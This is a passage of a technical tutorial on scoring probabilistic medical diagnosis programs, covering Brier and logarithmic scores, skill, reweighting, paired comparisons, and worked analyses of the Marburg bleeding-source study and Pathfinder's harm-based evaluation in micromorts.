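Skill can also be negative. Kattan and Gerds distinguish a useless model, which gives every patient the overall frequency, from a harmful one, which gives random probabilities that doctors may act on. If half the patients have the disease, the useless model scores 0.25. A model that gives random probabilities between 0% and 100% scores 0.333 on average, a skill of −33%, and one that gives either 0% or 100% at random averages 0.5, a skill of −100%. All three models have an AUROC of 0.5.

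### When the disease is rare

If a disease affects 1% of patients, giving every patient a probability of 1% produces a two-outcome score of 0.01 × 0.99² + 0.99 × 0.01² = 0.0099. This looks excellent on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 is perfect, but the forecasts don't help identify which patients have the disease.

A useful program scores only slightly better. Suppose it gives 200 of 10,000 patients a 25% probability each, and 50 of them have the disease. It gives the other 9,800 a probability of 0.5% each, and they include the remaining 50 cases. Doctors could find half the cases by testing 2% of the patients. Yet the program's score is 0.0087, which rounds to the same 0.01 as the baseline. Its skill of 12% shows the improvement more clearly.

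### Mistakes in reading a Brier score

Hoessly's paper on the two-outcome Brier score is mainly about five wrong inferences that people draw from it.

A perfect model can have a Brier score above 0, although *Inaccurate Risk Assessment by the ACS NSQIP Risk Calculator in Aortic Surgery* calls a score of 0 "representative of a perfect model". Hoessly counts predictions as perfect if they equal each patient's true risk. A perfect prediction for a patient with a true risk of 10% has an expected score of 0.09, and no other prediction has a better expected score. When Hoessly simulated patients whose true risks were spread evenly from 0% to 100%, perfect predictions typically scored 0.167. A program can score 0 only if it states nothing but 0% and 100% and is never wrong, so a score of 0 should raise suspicion of an error, such as a final diagnosis included in the input data.

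This argument is stronger for forecasts than for diagnoses. Nobody can know today whether a patient will be back in hospital next month, but an appendix is already either inflamed or not, and a decisive test can justify a probability of 100%. The best achievable score in diagnosis therefore depends on which findings the program receives.

People can be badly misled if they take a lower score to mean a better model when the models were tested on different patients. Hoessly used American survey data to model people's risks of smoking and of osteoporosis, and treated the modelled risks as true. Predictions that exactly matched the smoking risks scored 0.168. Predictions that overstated the osteoporosis risks by 10 percentage points scored 0.064, because only 7% of people had osteoporosis, while 26% smoked. The problem can remain even when the condition is equally common in both groups. If everyone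 has a true risk of 50%, perfect predictions score 0.25, but if the risks are spread evenly from 0% to 100%, predictions with random errors of up to 20 points score 0.179.

A low score does not guarantee good calibration either. In an example from Hoessly, one model correctly gives two patients risks of 30% and 70%, for an expected score of 0.21. Another model gives risks of about 44% and 100% to two patients whose true risks are 20% and 80%. Its expected score is also 0.21 (Hoessly gives 0.2), although it overstates the risk by 22 percentage points on average.

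The expected gap between the frequency baseline and perfect predictions equals the variance of the true risks, so when patients' risks are similar, even a perfect model can score only slightly better than the baseline. In the smoking simulation the gap was 0.026, which gives a perfect model a skill of about 13%. The figure for osteoporosis was about 17%. *Calibration of cause-specific absolute risk for external validation* gives the usual reading of skill, in which 1 is a perfect model and 0 a useless one, but the highest achievable skill may be far below 1. The 7% skill for prostate cancer could be a poor result or close to the best possible, and the skill score alone cannot show which.

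Even perfect predictions can score worse than the baseline by chance. In Hoessly's simulations with 300 patients, this happened 6% of the time when the true risks lay between 0% and 20%, and 3% of the time when they lay between 30% and 70%. Hoessly expects trouble with the baseline mainly in small studies. That is true of chance results, but when patients have similar risks, even a perfect model will score close to the baseline however many patients there are.

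### Scores that give rare diseases more weight

In an overall average, each disease counts in proportion to its frequency, so errors on rare diseases barely change the score. A program that gave all four Leeds patients with diverticular disease a 100% probability of another diagnosis would add only 0.026 to its full quadratic score over the 304 patients. This problem is old, and the third paper of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis* has a separate section on uncommon diseases.

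An obvious remedy is to average the scores within each disease and then weight the diseases equally. This shows how well the program does for people who have a particular disease, which matters to patients. It also shows how poorly a program does if it always states 1%. That program scores 0.98 for patients with the disease and 0.0001 for the rest, so its equally weighted average is 0.49.

The new average is improper. Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues (2015), in *Forecaster's Dilemma*, explain that when the weight on a score depends on the outcome, a forecaster gets the best expected score by multiplying each outcome's true probability by its weight and rescaling the results to sum to 1. If 1% of patients have a disease, weighting the groups with and without it equally makes each patient with the disease count 99 times as much as a patient without it. For a patient whose true risk is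 10%, the forecaster would then get the best expected score by stating 92%.

Looking only at patients who had the disease is worse still, because stating 100% for everyone then gets the best possible score. Lerch and colleagues simulated this problem with forecasts of a varying quantity. Over all cases, a perfect forecaster had an average logarithmic penalty of 1.22, against 5.90 for one who always forecast far too high. On the highest 5% of outcomes alone, the exaggerating forecaster had the lower penalty, 1.88 against 2.30. A hospital that reviews a program only on the patients who died will make the same mistake. Average scores for patients with a particular disease are worth publishing as a description, but nobody should use them to choose or tune a program.

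*Reweighting to another case mix* estimates how the program would score where the disease is more or less common. *Aligning Evaluation with Clinical Priorities* (Flores, Smith and colleagues, 2025) gives the calculation for a yes-or-no diagnosis. Suppose 30% of the test patients had appendicitis, and a general practice expects 3%.

1. Each patient with appendicitis gets a weight of 0.03/0.30 = 0.1, and each patient without it gets 0.97/0.70 = 1.386.
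2. The stated probabilities must change too, by Bayes' theorem. The odds of appendicitis are multiplied by 0.1/1.386 = 0.072, which turns a probability of 72% into 16%.
3. The weighted average of the scores for these new probabilities estimates the score in the general practice.

The second step keeps the score proper. If 72% was the true probability in the hospital, 16% is the true one in the practice, so a program that gives true probabilities still has the best expected score. Skipping the step would penalize the program for giving correct probabilities in the hospital. The method assumes that people with appendicitis show the same findings in both places, and that people without it do too. This is doubtful here because general practitioners see many patients earlier, before the typical signs have developed. Reweighting towards a rare disease also makes the score less precise. If 10 of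 1,000 test patients have the disease and the analyst reweights to 50%, those 10 people carry half the total weight.

Dividing patients into *subgroups* keeps the score proper as long as the groups depend only on what was known before the diagnosis, such as age, symptoms or the stated probability itself. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (Wang, Zhang and Oberst, 2025) used discharge summaries from earlier admissions to estimate how likely each finding was before the X-ray was taken. For fluid in the lungs, the program's AUROC was 0.90 in the quarter of cases with the lowest prior probability and 0.81 in the quarter with the highest, so it was worse at telling patients with the condition from those without it when a doctor would already have suspected it.

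Wang and colleagues also paired each image that showed a finding with one that did not but had nearly the same prior probability. On these pairs, the AUROC for a collapsed lung fell from 0.879 to 0.722. Calibration also got worse, but this should not count against the program. Half of the paired images show the finding by design, so probabilities that were right for the original patients would now be too low.

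Each subgroup needs its own baseline. If a group has equal numbers of men and women, and 30% of the men and 70% of the women have a disease, a program that gives every man a probability of 30% and every woman 70% has a skill of 16% overall but zero within each sex.

*Weighted Brier Score* (2024) leaves the patients' weights unchanged and puts more weight on the probabilities at which doctors change their decisions. This keeps the score proper and raises the question of how harmful each kind of mistake is.

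### Testing on new patients

A program usually scores better on the patients used to develop it than on others. Suppose half of all patients have a disease and the findings carry no information about it. A developer sorts the patients into groups of five with identical findings, and the program gives each patient a probability equal to the share of their group that had the disease. These shares differ between groups only by chance, but on the original patients the program's expected score is 0.25 × (1 − 1/5) = 0.20, an apparent skill of 20%. On new patients it is 0.25 × (1 + 1/5) = 0.30, worse than the 0.25 from stating 50% for everyone.

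Hilden and Gerds showed the same effect with two decision trees, a "greedy" one that fitted its training patients closely and a "modest" one. *The Brier score does not evaluate the clinical utility of diagnostic tests* reports that the modest tree had the better Brier score on separate patients, but the greedy tree did better on the net reclassification index.

Developers therefore build a program on a *training set* and score it on a separate *test set*. They have to split the data by patient, since two X-rays of one person are much alike. Wang and colleagues made sure that no patient's images or notes appeared in both sets. In small studies, the results also depend on which patients happen to fall in each set, and Kattan and Gerds warn that this affects their prostate cancer results considerably. Cross-validation reduces this problem. Developers divide the patients into, say, five parts,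 and test a program on each part after building it from the other four.

### Comparing two programs

Even on new patients, an average score depends partly on chance. Its standard error is the standard deviation of the individual scores divided by the square root of the number of patients. The overconfident program that stated 90% or 10% for 100 patients scored 0.01 on 75 of them and 0.81 on 25, an average of 0.21. The standard deviation is 0.35 and the standard error 0.035, so a 95% confidence interval runs from 0.14 to 0.28, which is too wide to be of much use.

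Comparisons can be far more precise if both programs assess the same patients. Some patients are hard to diagnose and raise both programs' scores, and subtracting one score from the other for each patient removes most of that shared variation. Here are invented results for 200 patients with two possible diseases, in the two-outcome form:

| Patients | Probability for the actual disease (A / B) | Score (A / B) | Difference, A − B |
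|---|---|---|---|
| 120 | 90% / 80% | 0.01 / 0.04 | −0.03 |
| 50 | 70% / 60% | 0.09 / 0.16 | −0.07 |
| 30 | 20% / 30% | 0.64 / 0.49 | +0.15 |

Both programs have a non-error rate of 85%. The comparison of their scores goes as follows:

1. A averages 0.1245 and B averages 0.1375. The mean difference is −0.013, in A's favour.
2. The mean of the squared differences is 0.00514. Subtracting the square of the mean difference leaves a variance of 0.00497, and so a standard deviation of 0.0705.
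3. Dividing by √200 gives a standard error of 0.0050.
4. The 95% confidence interval is −0.013 ± 1.96 × 0.0050, or from −0.023 to −0.003.

The interval excludes zero, so chance is unlikely to explain A's lead. Lerch and colleagues describe a test statistic for comparing forecasters, the mean difference divided by its standard error, which is −2.6 here.

If A and B had each assessed a separate group of 200 patients and got the same averages, the standard error of the difference would have been 0.019 and the interval would have run from −0.050 to +0.024. Each group would have needed nearly 15 times as many patients to match the precision of the paired comparison. If a paper gives only a separate confidence interval for each program's score, readers can't see most of the precision gained by using the same patients. Here the two intervals overlap heavily, even though A is clearly ahead.

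*Bootstrapping* gives a similar interval without a formula, and it also works for skill scores. The analyst draws 200 patients at random from the original 200, allowing repeats, and recalculates the difference between the programs. After thousands of such draws, the interval is the range covering the middle 95% of the results. Each draw has to keep both programs' scores for a patient together, and if a patient has several records in the data, those have to stay together too.

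Neither method corrects for the number of comparisons. Wang and colleagues tested differences for 13 X-ray findings. If the tests were independent, each at the usual 5% level, the chance of finding at least one difference that wasn't real would be about 49%. They widened their intervals with the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% by the number of tests. A similar problem arises when someone picks the best of 20 programs on one test set. The winner's score is probably partly due to luck, so the program will tend to score worse on the next set of patients.

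## A full evaluation worked through: finding the source of bleeding

People who vomit blood or pass black, tarry stools are usually bleeding from the gullet, the stomach or the duodenum, the part of the gut just below the stomach. Doctors can normally find the source with an endoscope, a flexible tube with a camera, though this carries some risk and discomfort. Ohmann and colleagues wanted to know how well a doctor or a computer could identify the source from the patient's history and a physical examination alone. Their study at the surgical clinic in Marburg, West Germany, applied most of the measures described so far to one group of patients.

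The clinic recorded 35 items of history and nine examination findings for 457 consecutive emergency patients between 1978 and early 1983. The team sorted the sources of bleeding into four categories: gastric (stomach) ulcer, duodenal ulcer, oesophageal varices (swollen veins in the gullet, usually caused by liver disease) and everything else. Finer categories would have left too few patients in each to estimate how often each finding occurs.

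The computer used independence Bayes and started from a probability of 25% for each category, roughly its frequency at the clinic. The frequencies of the findings came from the 362 patients admitted up to the end of 1981, and the 95 admitted after that formed the test set. For each test patient, one of four experienced clinicians took the history, filled in the computer's form and wrote down the most likely source. Every patient then had an endoscopy, almost always within four hours of admission. The team determined the actual disease from this and any later endoscopy, X-ray, tissue sample or operation.

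### A tie between the clinicians and the computer

The clinicians named the right source in 55 of 90 patients, or 61%, and made no prediction for the other five. The computer was right in 57 of 95, or 60%. On the 90 patients that both assessed, their results were:

| | Computer right | Computer wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Clinician right** | 40 | 15 |
| **Clinician wrong** | 16 | 19 |

Ohmann and colleagues used McNemar's test, which is based only on the patients whom one side got right and the other got wrong. The computer was right on 16 of these 31 patients and the clinicians on 15, so the difference was not significant. This does not show that the two were equally good, because the computer's lead of 1.1 percentage points had a standard error of about 6.2. The 95% confidence interval runs from 13 points in the computer's favour to 11 points in the clinicians'.

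The team took the 31 split results as a sign that the clinicians and the computer reached their diagnoses differently. But if their successes had been unrelated, about 43 patients would have had one right and one wrong answer. The clinicians and the computer tended to fail on the same patients, perhaps because those patients' findings were not very informative. Still, at least one of them was right in 71 of the 90 cases, or 79%. A doctor could benefit from this only by knowing which of the two to believe in each case, and could not tell that from the two diagnoses alone.

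The published percentages also make it possible to work out how often each side named each source:

| Source | Clinicians: right / actual cases | Clinicians: times named | Computer: right / actual cases | Computer: times named |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gastric ulcer | 10 / 18 | 22 | 10 / 21 | 18 |
| Duodenal ulcer | 14 / 18 | 29 | 8 / 19 | 22 |
| Varices | 18 / 23 | 21 | 19 / 24 | 23 |
| Other | 13 / 31 | 18 | 20 / 31 | 32 |

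The clinicians found most of the duodenal ulcers partly because they diagnosed that disease so often, and more than half of their 29 duodenal ulcer diagnoses were wrong. They missed most of the patients in the "other" category, where the computer did better. For varices, the clinicians' and the computer's results were almost identical.

### What the scores add

The computer gave the actual disease an average probability of 0.52, about twice the 0.25 that an indifferent system would give it. Its quadratic score was 0.59, compared with 0.75 for the indifferent system, and its modified logarithmic score was −1.00, compared with −1.26. On both scores, the computer was only about 21% of the way from the indifferent system to a perfect one. Using the actual disease frequencies as the baseline hardly changes this, because the four categories were similar in size, so that baseline's quadratic score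 is 0.74.

These scores are even less impressive when set beside a much cruder program. Suppose it named the same diseases as the computer, always gave the named disease 60%, and divided the other 40% equally among the remaining three. It would be right 60% of the time, so its quadratic score would be

1 − 0.6² − 3 × (0.4/3)² = 0.59

Its modified logarithmic score would be −1.00. Both scores are the same as the real computer's. The computer had varied its probabilities from patient to patient, which should have helped doctors tell strong diagnoses from weak ones, but it gained nothing on either score by doing so. (The crude program does have one unfair advantage, since nobody knew the figure of 60% before the test.)

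The computer's confident diagnoses were correct only slightly more often than the rest. In 60 of the 95 patients, no disease had a probability above 80%, so the computer was not sharp. The leading disease was correct in 33 of these patients (55%). In the other 35 patients, it was correct in 24 (69%), but if the probabilities had been reliable, it should have been correct in at least 28.

### How overconfident the computer was

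The team checked reliability with the expected-score test from the second paper of *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis*:

| Measure | Observed | Expected if the probabilities were reliable |
|---|---|---|
| Non-error rate | 60% | 73% |
| Average probability for the actual disease | 0.52 | 0.63 |
| Quadratic score (lower is better) | 0.59 | 0.37 |

The last row follows from the one above it. The expected average probability, 0.63, is also the mean sum of squared probabilities, so the observed quadratic score should be 1 − 2 × 0.52 + 0.63 = 0.59, which matches the published figure. The expected score is 1 − 0.63 = 0.37.

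These gaps are unlikely to be due to chance. The average leading probability was 73%, so the standard deviation of the non-error rate for 95 patients can be at most √(0.73 × 0.27 / 95), or about 4.6 percentage points. The 13-point shortfall is therefore at least about 2.8 standard deviations. Ohmann and colleagues report p < 0.01 for the non-error rate and p < 0.001 for the average probability.

They found no clear size bias. The probabilities for duodenal ulcer added up to 23.7 cases when there were 19, and those for varices to 21.2 when there were 24, but differences of this size could easily be due to chance. They then divided the probabilities into four equal intervals. In every category, diseases given a probability above 75% turned up less often than stated, and diseases given one below 25% turned up more often. These differences were statistically significant only for varices and for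 "other".

Ohmann and colleagues suspected that the computer had counted related findings as separate evidence. In support of this, they found that it was also overconfident about the 362 patients who had supplied its frequencies, so errors in those frequencies cannot be the whole explanation. False zeros may have worsened the overconfidence for new patients, because the program used plain proportions. Ohmann, Kunneke and colleagues (1986), in *Selection of Variables Using 'Independence Bayes' in Computer-Aided Diagnosis*, prevented such zeros by adding a small amount to every count. Under their formula, a yes-or-no finding that was absent from all 90 records of a disease would get a frequency of 0.5/91, or about 0.5%, instead of zero.

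### How much recalibration could have helped

It would be natural to blame the overconfidence for the whole difference between 0.59 and 0.37, but the published averages are enough to show that a simple correction would have recovered little of it. The correction moves every probability p towards 25%, replacing it with

a × p + (1 − a) × 0.25

where a is a number between 0 and 1. This changes the average probability for the actual disease to 0.25 + 0.27a and the mean sum of squares to 0.25 + 0.38a². The quadratic score then becomes

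0.75 − 0.54a + 0.38a²

The score is lowest at a = 0.71, where it is 0.56. A stated 90% would become 71%, and the average leading probability would fall from 73% to 59%, very close to the 60% of diagnoses that were correct. This one adjustment would have removed most of the overall overconfidence but improved the score by only 0.03. Even that figure slightly overstates the improvement, because a was fitted to the same patients used to test it.

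A more flexible correction might have helped more, but most of the gap probably reflects information that the computer did not have or did not use. Ohmann and colleagues reached a similar view by noting that a system which separates diseases well must give one disease a probability of nearly 100% in most patients. This computer's highest probability averaged only 73%, so its performance would have been disappointing even if every probability had been right.

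A better model might have extracted more from the same findings. *Bayes Theorem and Conditional Dependence of Symptoms*, published by the Marburg group in 1988, compared independence Bayes with versions that allowed for links between symptoms. The models performed similarly with few variables but differed markedly with many, where none was best on all of discrimination, sharpness and reliability. The group thought the links were worth including when a program uses many variables and is meant to tell diseases apart.

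Recalibrating the simple model is still a common alternative. Garcia, Noriega de la Colina and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretable and Calibrated Classification of Clinical Data Using Supervised Feature Binarization*, applied independence Bayes to records of diabetes, breast cancer and heart disease. They kept the model because a clinician can reproduce its result with a printed table and a calculator. They found that correcting the probabilities afterwards improved calibration on all three datasets.

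### Varices and ulcers

The overall scores were poor, but the computer was much better at ruling out some diseases than others. Ohmann and colleagues made an exclusion table in which a probability below 10% ruled a disease out. The computer ruled out varices in 18 of the 21 patients with gastric ulcers, in 89% of those with duodenal ulcers and in 84% of the "other" group. It was much worse at telling the two ulcers apart. It ruled out a duodenal ulcer in only 7 of the 21 patients with gastric ulcers, and a gastric ulcer in only 7 of the 19 with duodenal ulcers.

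A history of liver disease probably explains much of the success with varices. In the companion study, a procedure selected the most useful of 46 variables in 20 runs, each using a different random half of the patients. Liver disease was the only variable selected in every run. No finding pointed as consistently to either kind of ulcer, and the team thought the effects of heavy blood loss could mask the symptoms that normally distinguish the two.

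But liver disease can also be a misleading clue, because people who have it may bleed from an ulcer instead. In *The Development of a Scoring System for Acute Variceal Bleeding Risk*, Lin, Kao and colleagues (2026) studied 600 emergency visits by people with cirrhosis (severe scarring of the liver) and bleeding in the digestive tract. Endoscopy showed that varices were the source in only 279. They describe using early signs to tell the two kinds of bleeding apart as "a significant challenge".

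The computer was also sometimes wrong when it ruled out varices. It gave most of the 24 Marburg patients with varices a probability of varices near 100%, but it gave a few a probability near zero. An average for the whole group would hide these few patients, who are the most likely to be harmed if a doctor trusts the computer and stops considering varices.

The computer was right about as often as a clinician's first impression, so a hospital that knew only this might have used the computer instead. The quadratic and logarithmic scores show that the computer was a poor guide to the source of bleeding, and the reliability test shows that doctors should have discounted its high probabilities. The exclusion table suggests a narrower use for the computer, as an early indication of whether varices are likely. Ohmann and colleagues concluded that doctors who need an accurate early diagnosis must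 use endoscopy.

### Weaknesses of the study

With 95 test patients, the 95% confidence interval for the computer's non-error rate runs from about 50% to 70%. The companion study gives some reason to expect a rate near the lower end. It continued the same series until January 1985, adding 250 patients admitted after the original 362. A version of the program with 20 selected variables was right for 67% of the patients used to build it, but only 46% of the 250. These figures are not directly comparable with the original 60%, because this version used fewer variables and the team found that adding variables generally improved accuracy.

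About 18% of the patients had more than one lesion. If only one lesion showed signs of bleeding, the team counted that one. Otherwise, two clinicians decided which was the main source. The computer's accuracy was about 10 percentage points higher in patients with a single lesion, so some of its errors may come from the rule that each patient has exactly one disease. The two clinicians came from the same endoscopy unit as the four who made the predictions. If either knew a colleague's first guess, it could have biased the final diagnosis in the clinicians' favour.

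Records were also incomplete. For 19% of patients, more than a fifth of the data was missing, mainly because some arrived too ill to give a full history. Missing data lowered the computer's accuracy by about 9 points. Ohmann and colleagues judged that missing data and multiple lesions together explained only part of the poor results.

The most important gap is that the clinicians named a disease without saying how likely it was, so the team could calculate probability scores only for the computer. Treating each named disease as a 100% prediction would give the clinicians a quadratic score of 0.78, worse than the indifferent system, but they never claimed to be certain. If they had given each named disease 61% and divided the rest equally among the other diseases, they would have scored 0.58, about the same as the computer. They might have scored much better if they knew which of their diagnoses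 were doubtful, or worse if they were as overconfident as the computer.

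## From scores to harm: weighing mistakes by their consequences

The quadratic and logarithmic scores penalize missing a cancer the same as missing a cold. *An Empirical Comparison of Three Inference Methods* (Heckerman, 1988) gives an example from lymph-node disease. A patient with a viral infection who is misdiagnosed with cat-scratch disease, a bacterial infection, takes unnecessary antibiotics for several weeks. A patient with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, who is misdiagnosed with a viral infection goes untreated. By the time the patient seeks help again, the chance of a cure has fallen from 90% to less than 20%.

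Suppose a program gave the actual disease 30% and the wrong one 70% in both cases. Its quadratic score is 0.98 and its logarithmic score is −1.20 each time, although one mistake leads to a few weeks of pills and the other may well kill the patient.

### Letting the program choose the treatment

Habbema and Hilden (1981), in *The Measurement of Performance in Probabilistic Diagnosis IV*, proposed grading a program by the harm patients would suffer if it decided their treatment. They called this a provisional strategy, since a real program only advises a doctor. The calculation needs a table of losses, in which L(t, j) is the harm to a patient who has disease j and receives treatment t. For each patient:

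1. Work out the expected loss of every treatment from the stated probabilities, Σ pⱼ L(t, j).
2. Choose the treatment with the smallest expected loss.
3. Look up the loss from that treatment, given the patient's actual disease.

The program's score is the average of these losses over all patients, and lower is better.

Suppose a surgeon can either operate or wait, and the patient has either appendicitis or non-specific pain. The losses, in invented points, are:

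| | Appendicitis | Non-specific pain |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | 2 | 2 |
| Wait | 10 | 0 |

If the stated probability of appendicitis is p, operating has an expected loss of 2 and waiting has an expected loss of 10p, so operating is better when p is above 20%, the *treatment threshold*. In general, the threshold is C / (C + B), where C is the harm of treating someone without the disease and B is the harm that treatment prevents in someone who has it. Here C is 2 and B is 10 − 2 = 8.

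Now suppose 100 patients have the same findings and 25 of them have appendicitis. One program gives them all a 15% probability of appendicitis, and another gives them all 45%:

| | Program that says 15% | Program that says 45% |
|---|---|---|
| Non-error rate | 75% | 75% |
| Quadratic score, two-outcome form (lower is better) | 0.198 | 0.228 |
| Logarithmic score (higher is better) | −0.596 | −0.648 |
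| Treatment | Wait | Operate |
| Average loss (lower is better) | 2.5 | 2.0 |

The program that estimates 15% is closer to the true 25% and has the better quadratic and logarithmic scores. But its estimate is on the wrong side of the threshold, so its patients come to more harm.

The average loss also doesn't distinguish between probabilities that lead to the same decision. A program that gave all 100 patients a probability of 99% would have the same average loss of 2.0, because the surgeon would still operate on everyone. The average loss is therefore proper but not strictly proper, like the non-error rate, although its threshold comes from the harm to patients.

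Habbema and Hilden saw the main difficulty as obtaining good values for the losses. In the example, if the loss for waiting with appendicitis were 6 points instead of 10, the threshold would rise to 33%. The program that gives 15% would then have an average loss of 1.5, against 2.0 for the other, and the ranking would reverse. Losses also differ between patients, since an operation is riskier for a frail 80-year-old than for a healthy student. Habbema and Hilden extended their method to losses that vary in this way, but the extension requires even more values.

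### Pathfinder

Pathfinder is a program that helps pathologists identify lymph-node diseases from what they see under a microscope. Researchers at Stanford University and the University of Southern California began work on it in 1983, and it came to cover more than 60 diseases. *An Evaluation of the Diagnostic Accuracy of Pathfinder* (Heckerman and Nathwani, 1991) compared two versions. Pathfinder 1 used independence Bayes, while Pathfinder 2 used a Bayesian network that could allow for links between findings. Bharat Nathwani, an expert on lymph nodes, supplied the probabilities for both versions from personal judgement.

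They tested the programs on 53 cases that other pathologists had referred to Nathwani. A pathologist with less experience of lymph nodes looked at the slides and entered the findings. Nathwani then rated each program's probabilities from 0 to 10, without knowing which version had produced them. Pathfinder 1 averaged 7.99 and Pathfinder 2 averaged 8.94. The difference was unlikely to be due to chance (p = 0.007), but nobody could tell from the ratings whether a gain of about one point was worth the 40 extra hours it took to build Pathfinder 2.

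Heckerman and Nathwani also looked for the causes of the difference in the 12 cases where Pathfinder 2's rating was more than 1.5 points higher. The links between findings contributed in eight of them. The pathologist had entered related findings in only three of these eight. In the other five, the network had helped earlier, by making the questions to Nathwani more specific. For example, it is easier to say what colour a cell's contents will be in a given disease if one knows the cell type.

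To measure the value of the improvement, they calculated an *inferential loss* for each case:

1. Find the diagnosis that would be best for the patient if Pathfinder's probabilities were right, given how bad each possible misdiagnosis would be.
2. Find the best diagnosis in the same way from a set of reference probabilities.
3. Using the reference probabilities for both diagnoses, subtract the expected benefit of Pathfinder's diagnosis from that of the reference diagnosis.

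Suppose the reference gives Hodgkin's disease a probability of 10% and mononucleosis, a much less harmful disease, 90%. In invented units, mistaking Hodgkin's disease for mononucleosis causes a harm of 400,000, and the opposite mistake causes a harm of 20,000. The expected harm is 0.1 × 400,000 = 40,000 for diagnosing mononucleosis and 0.9 × 20,000 = 18,000 for diagnosing Hodgkin's disease. Hodgkin's disease is therefore the better diagnosis, even though mononucleosis is nine times as likely.

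A program that gave Hodgkin's disease only 2% would lead to a diagnosis of mononucleosis, with an inferential loss of 40,000 − 18,000 = 22,000. A program that gave Hodgkin's disease 30% would have a loss of zero, because it would lead to the same diagnosis as the reference.

### Measuring harm in micromorts

Heckerman and Nathwani measured the harm of a misdiagnosis in *micromorts*, each a one-in-a-million chance of death, because they needed a unit that could cover both two weeks of unnecessary antibiotics and an untreated cancer. They thought the values should reflect a patient's preferences, so Nathwani imagined having each disease and answered as a patient. This was partly to remove an expert's biases, such as embarrassment at a wrong diagnosis or an interest in telling apart diseases that need the same treatment.

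To rate serious outcomes, Nathwani imagined having a misdiagnosed disease, such as Hodgkin's disease mistaken for mononucleosis, and being offered a magic pill that would either restore perfect health or kill instantly and painlessly. The highest risk of death Nathwani would accept in taking the pill measured how bad the situation was.

Nathwani put a dollar value on avoiding each minor outcome. To convert dollars to micromorts, Heckerman and Nathwani worked out how much Nathwani would pay to avoid various small risks of death, which came to about $20 per micromort. Two weeks of antibiotics, which Nathwani would pay $100 to avoid, therefore counted as 5 micromorts. The conversion holds only for small risks, because someone who would accept a 1 in 10,000 risk of death for $1,000 would not agree to certain death for $10 million.

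With about 60 diseases, there are 3,600 pairs of actual disease and diagnosis. Nathwani sorted the diseases into 36 groups, so that diseases in the same group had the same treatment and outlook, which left 1,296 pairs. Breaking the harms into parts, such as the effect of delayed treatment, removed more than 80% of the remaining questions. Building the table still took about 60 hours.

The results were:

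| | Pathfinder 1 | Pathfinder 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis matched the reference | 47 of 53 | 50 of 53 |
| Mean inferential loss | 340 micromorts | 16 micromorts |
| Standard deviation | 1,684 | 104 |

At $20 per micromort, the difference of 324 micromorts is worth $6,480, and Heckerman and Nathwani gave the gain as about $6,000 a case. At $400 an hour for the two of them together, the gain from three cases would cover the cost of the 40 extra hours.

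But the estimate depends on very few patients. Pathfinder 1 had a loss above zero in at most six cases, and the mean and standard deviation of its losses imply that one case accounted for at least 47% of the total. In Heckerman and Nathwani's test, the probability of a difference this large arising by chance was 8%. The ratings showed a much clearer difference because they could change in every case.

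### Why the reference was one expert's opinion

The other scores use each patient's actual disease as the reference. Heckerman and Nathwani had two objections to this. One was that correct probabilities can look bad in a single case, but they did not consider this serious because such bad luck evens out over many cases.

They were more concerned about the findings. Experts tend to recognise a disease at a glance and then report mostly the features that confirm it, so both versions did well when an expert entered the findings. Pathologists with less experience overlook or misidentify some features. In an earlier study, these errors completely hid the difference between the two versions when the actual disease was the reference.

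Nathwani therefore read the less experienced pathologist's list of findings, without the slides, and wrote down a probability for each disease. Using these as the reference probabilities made the comparison between the two versions fairer, since everyone worked from the same list, but it also meant that Nathwani's inferential loss was zero in every case by definition. Any disagreement with Nathwani could only count against Pathfinder, even if Pathfinder was right.

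Pathfinder 2's loss of 16 micromorts was small and not significantly above zero. Because Nathwani supplied the program's probabilities, the reference and the harms, this result shows that Pathfinder 2 reproduced Nathwani's judgement closely. It does not support Heckerman and Nathwani's stronger conclusion that the program was at least as accurate as the expert. Testing whether Nathwani's judgement was right would require comparing it with the patients' actual diseases.

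### Three ways of combining evidence

Heckerman's 1988 comparison used an earlier version of Pathfinder and a similar reference. It tested three ways of turning the same expert judgements into probabilities. The first was independence Bayes. The second, the *odds-likelihood* method, also assumes that findings are unrelated among all patients who do not have a given disease, so its probabilities do not sum to 1 and need rescaling. The third, *naive Dempster–Shafer*, was an early invention of the research group, loosely inspired by a theory of belief. With this method, evidence against a disease never lowers its score.

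Heckerman drew 26 cases at random, with no two diagnoses the same, and weighted them by how common each disease was. Two cases dropped out because Nathwani found the lists of findings confusing. For the other 24, the results were:

| Method | Mean loss compared with the reference, in micromorts | Expert's rating (0–10) |
|---|---|---|
| Independence Bayes, diagnosis with the least expected harm | 811 | 8.52 |
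| Independence Bayes, most probable disease | 831 | 8.52 |
| Odds-likelihood, most probable disease | 831 | 7.33 |
| Naive Dempster–Shafer, most probable disease | 10,587 | 0.03 |

Nathwani rated the odds-likelihood probabilities more than a point lower than those from independence Bayes, but using them would have done patients no more harm. The naive Dempster–Shafer method was far worse on both measures. Using it instead of independence Bayes would have been as harmful as exposing each patient to an extra 1 in 100 risk of death.

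Taking harm into account when choosing the diagnosis saved only 20 micromorts. In 20 of the 24 cases, 95% of the probability was on diseases that called for the same treatment, so the choice of diagnosis made little difference. It would matter more at a first examination, when several diseases with different treatments often remain possible.

The study also shows how unstable such values can be. Nathwani reordered the outcomes considerably after having to put figures on them, and remarked, "The dollar is forcing me to think very carefully!" In 1988, Nathwani's answers came to $10 per micromort, half the later figure. At that price, the gain from Pathfinder 2 would be about $3,200 a case instead of $6,480.

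### Ordinary scores as averages over thresholds

The quadratic and logarithmic scores are related to harm because each is an average of losses over many treatment thresholds. For one disease and one treatment with threshold c, we can scale the harms so that treating someone without the disease has a harm of c and failing to treat someone with it has a harm of 1 − c. At a threshold of 10%, the harms are 0.1 and 0.9, so a missed case is nine times as bad as an unnecessary treatment.

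Suppose a patient has the disease and the program gave it a probability of 70%. A doctor whose treatment threshold c is below 70% treats the patient, with no loss. A doctor whose threshold is above 70% does not, and the loss is 1 − c. On a graph of loss against threshold, this loss forms a triangle that falls from a height of 0.3 at c = 0.7 to zero at c = 1. Its area is 0.3 × 0.3 / 2 = 0.045, which is half the two-outcome quadratic score of 0.09.

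For any stated probability p, the average loss over all thresholds is

∫ₚ¹ (1 − c) dc = (1 − p)² / 2 if the disease is present

∫₀ᵖ c dc = p² / 2 if it is absent

The quadratic score is therefore twice the average loss when every threshold from 0% to 100% has equal weight. If each threshold instead has a weight of 1 / (c(1 − c)), the integrals become

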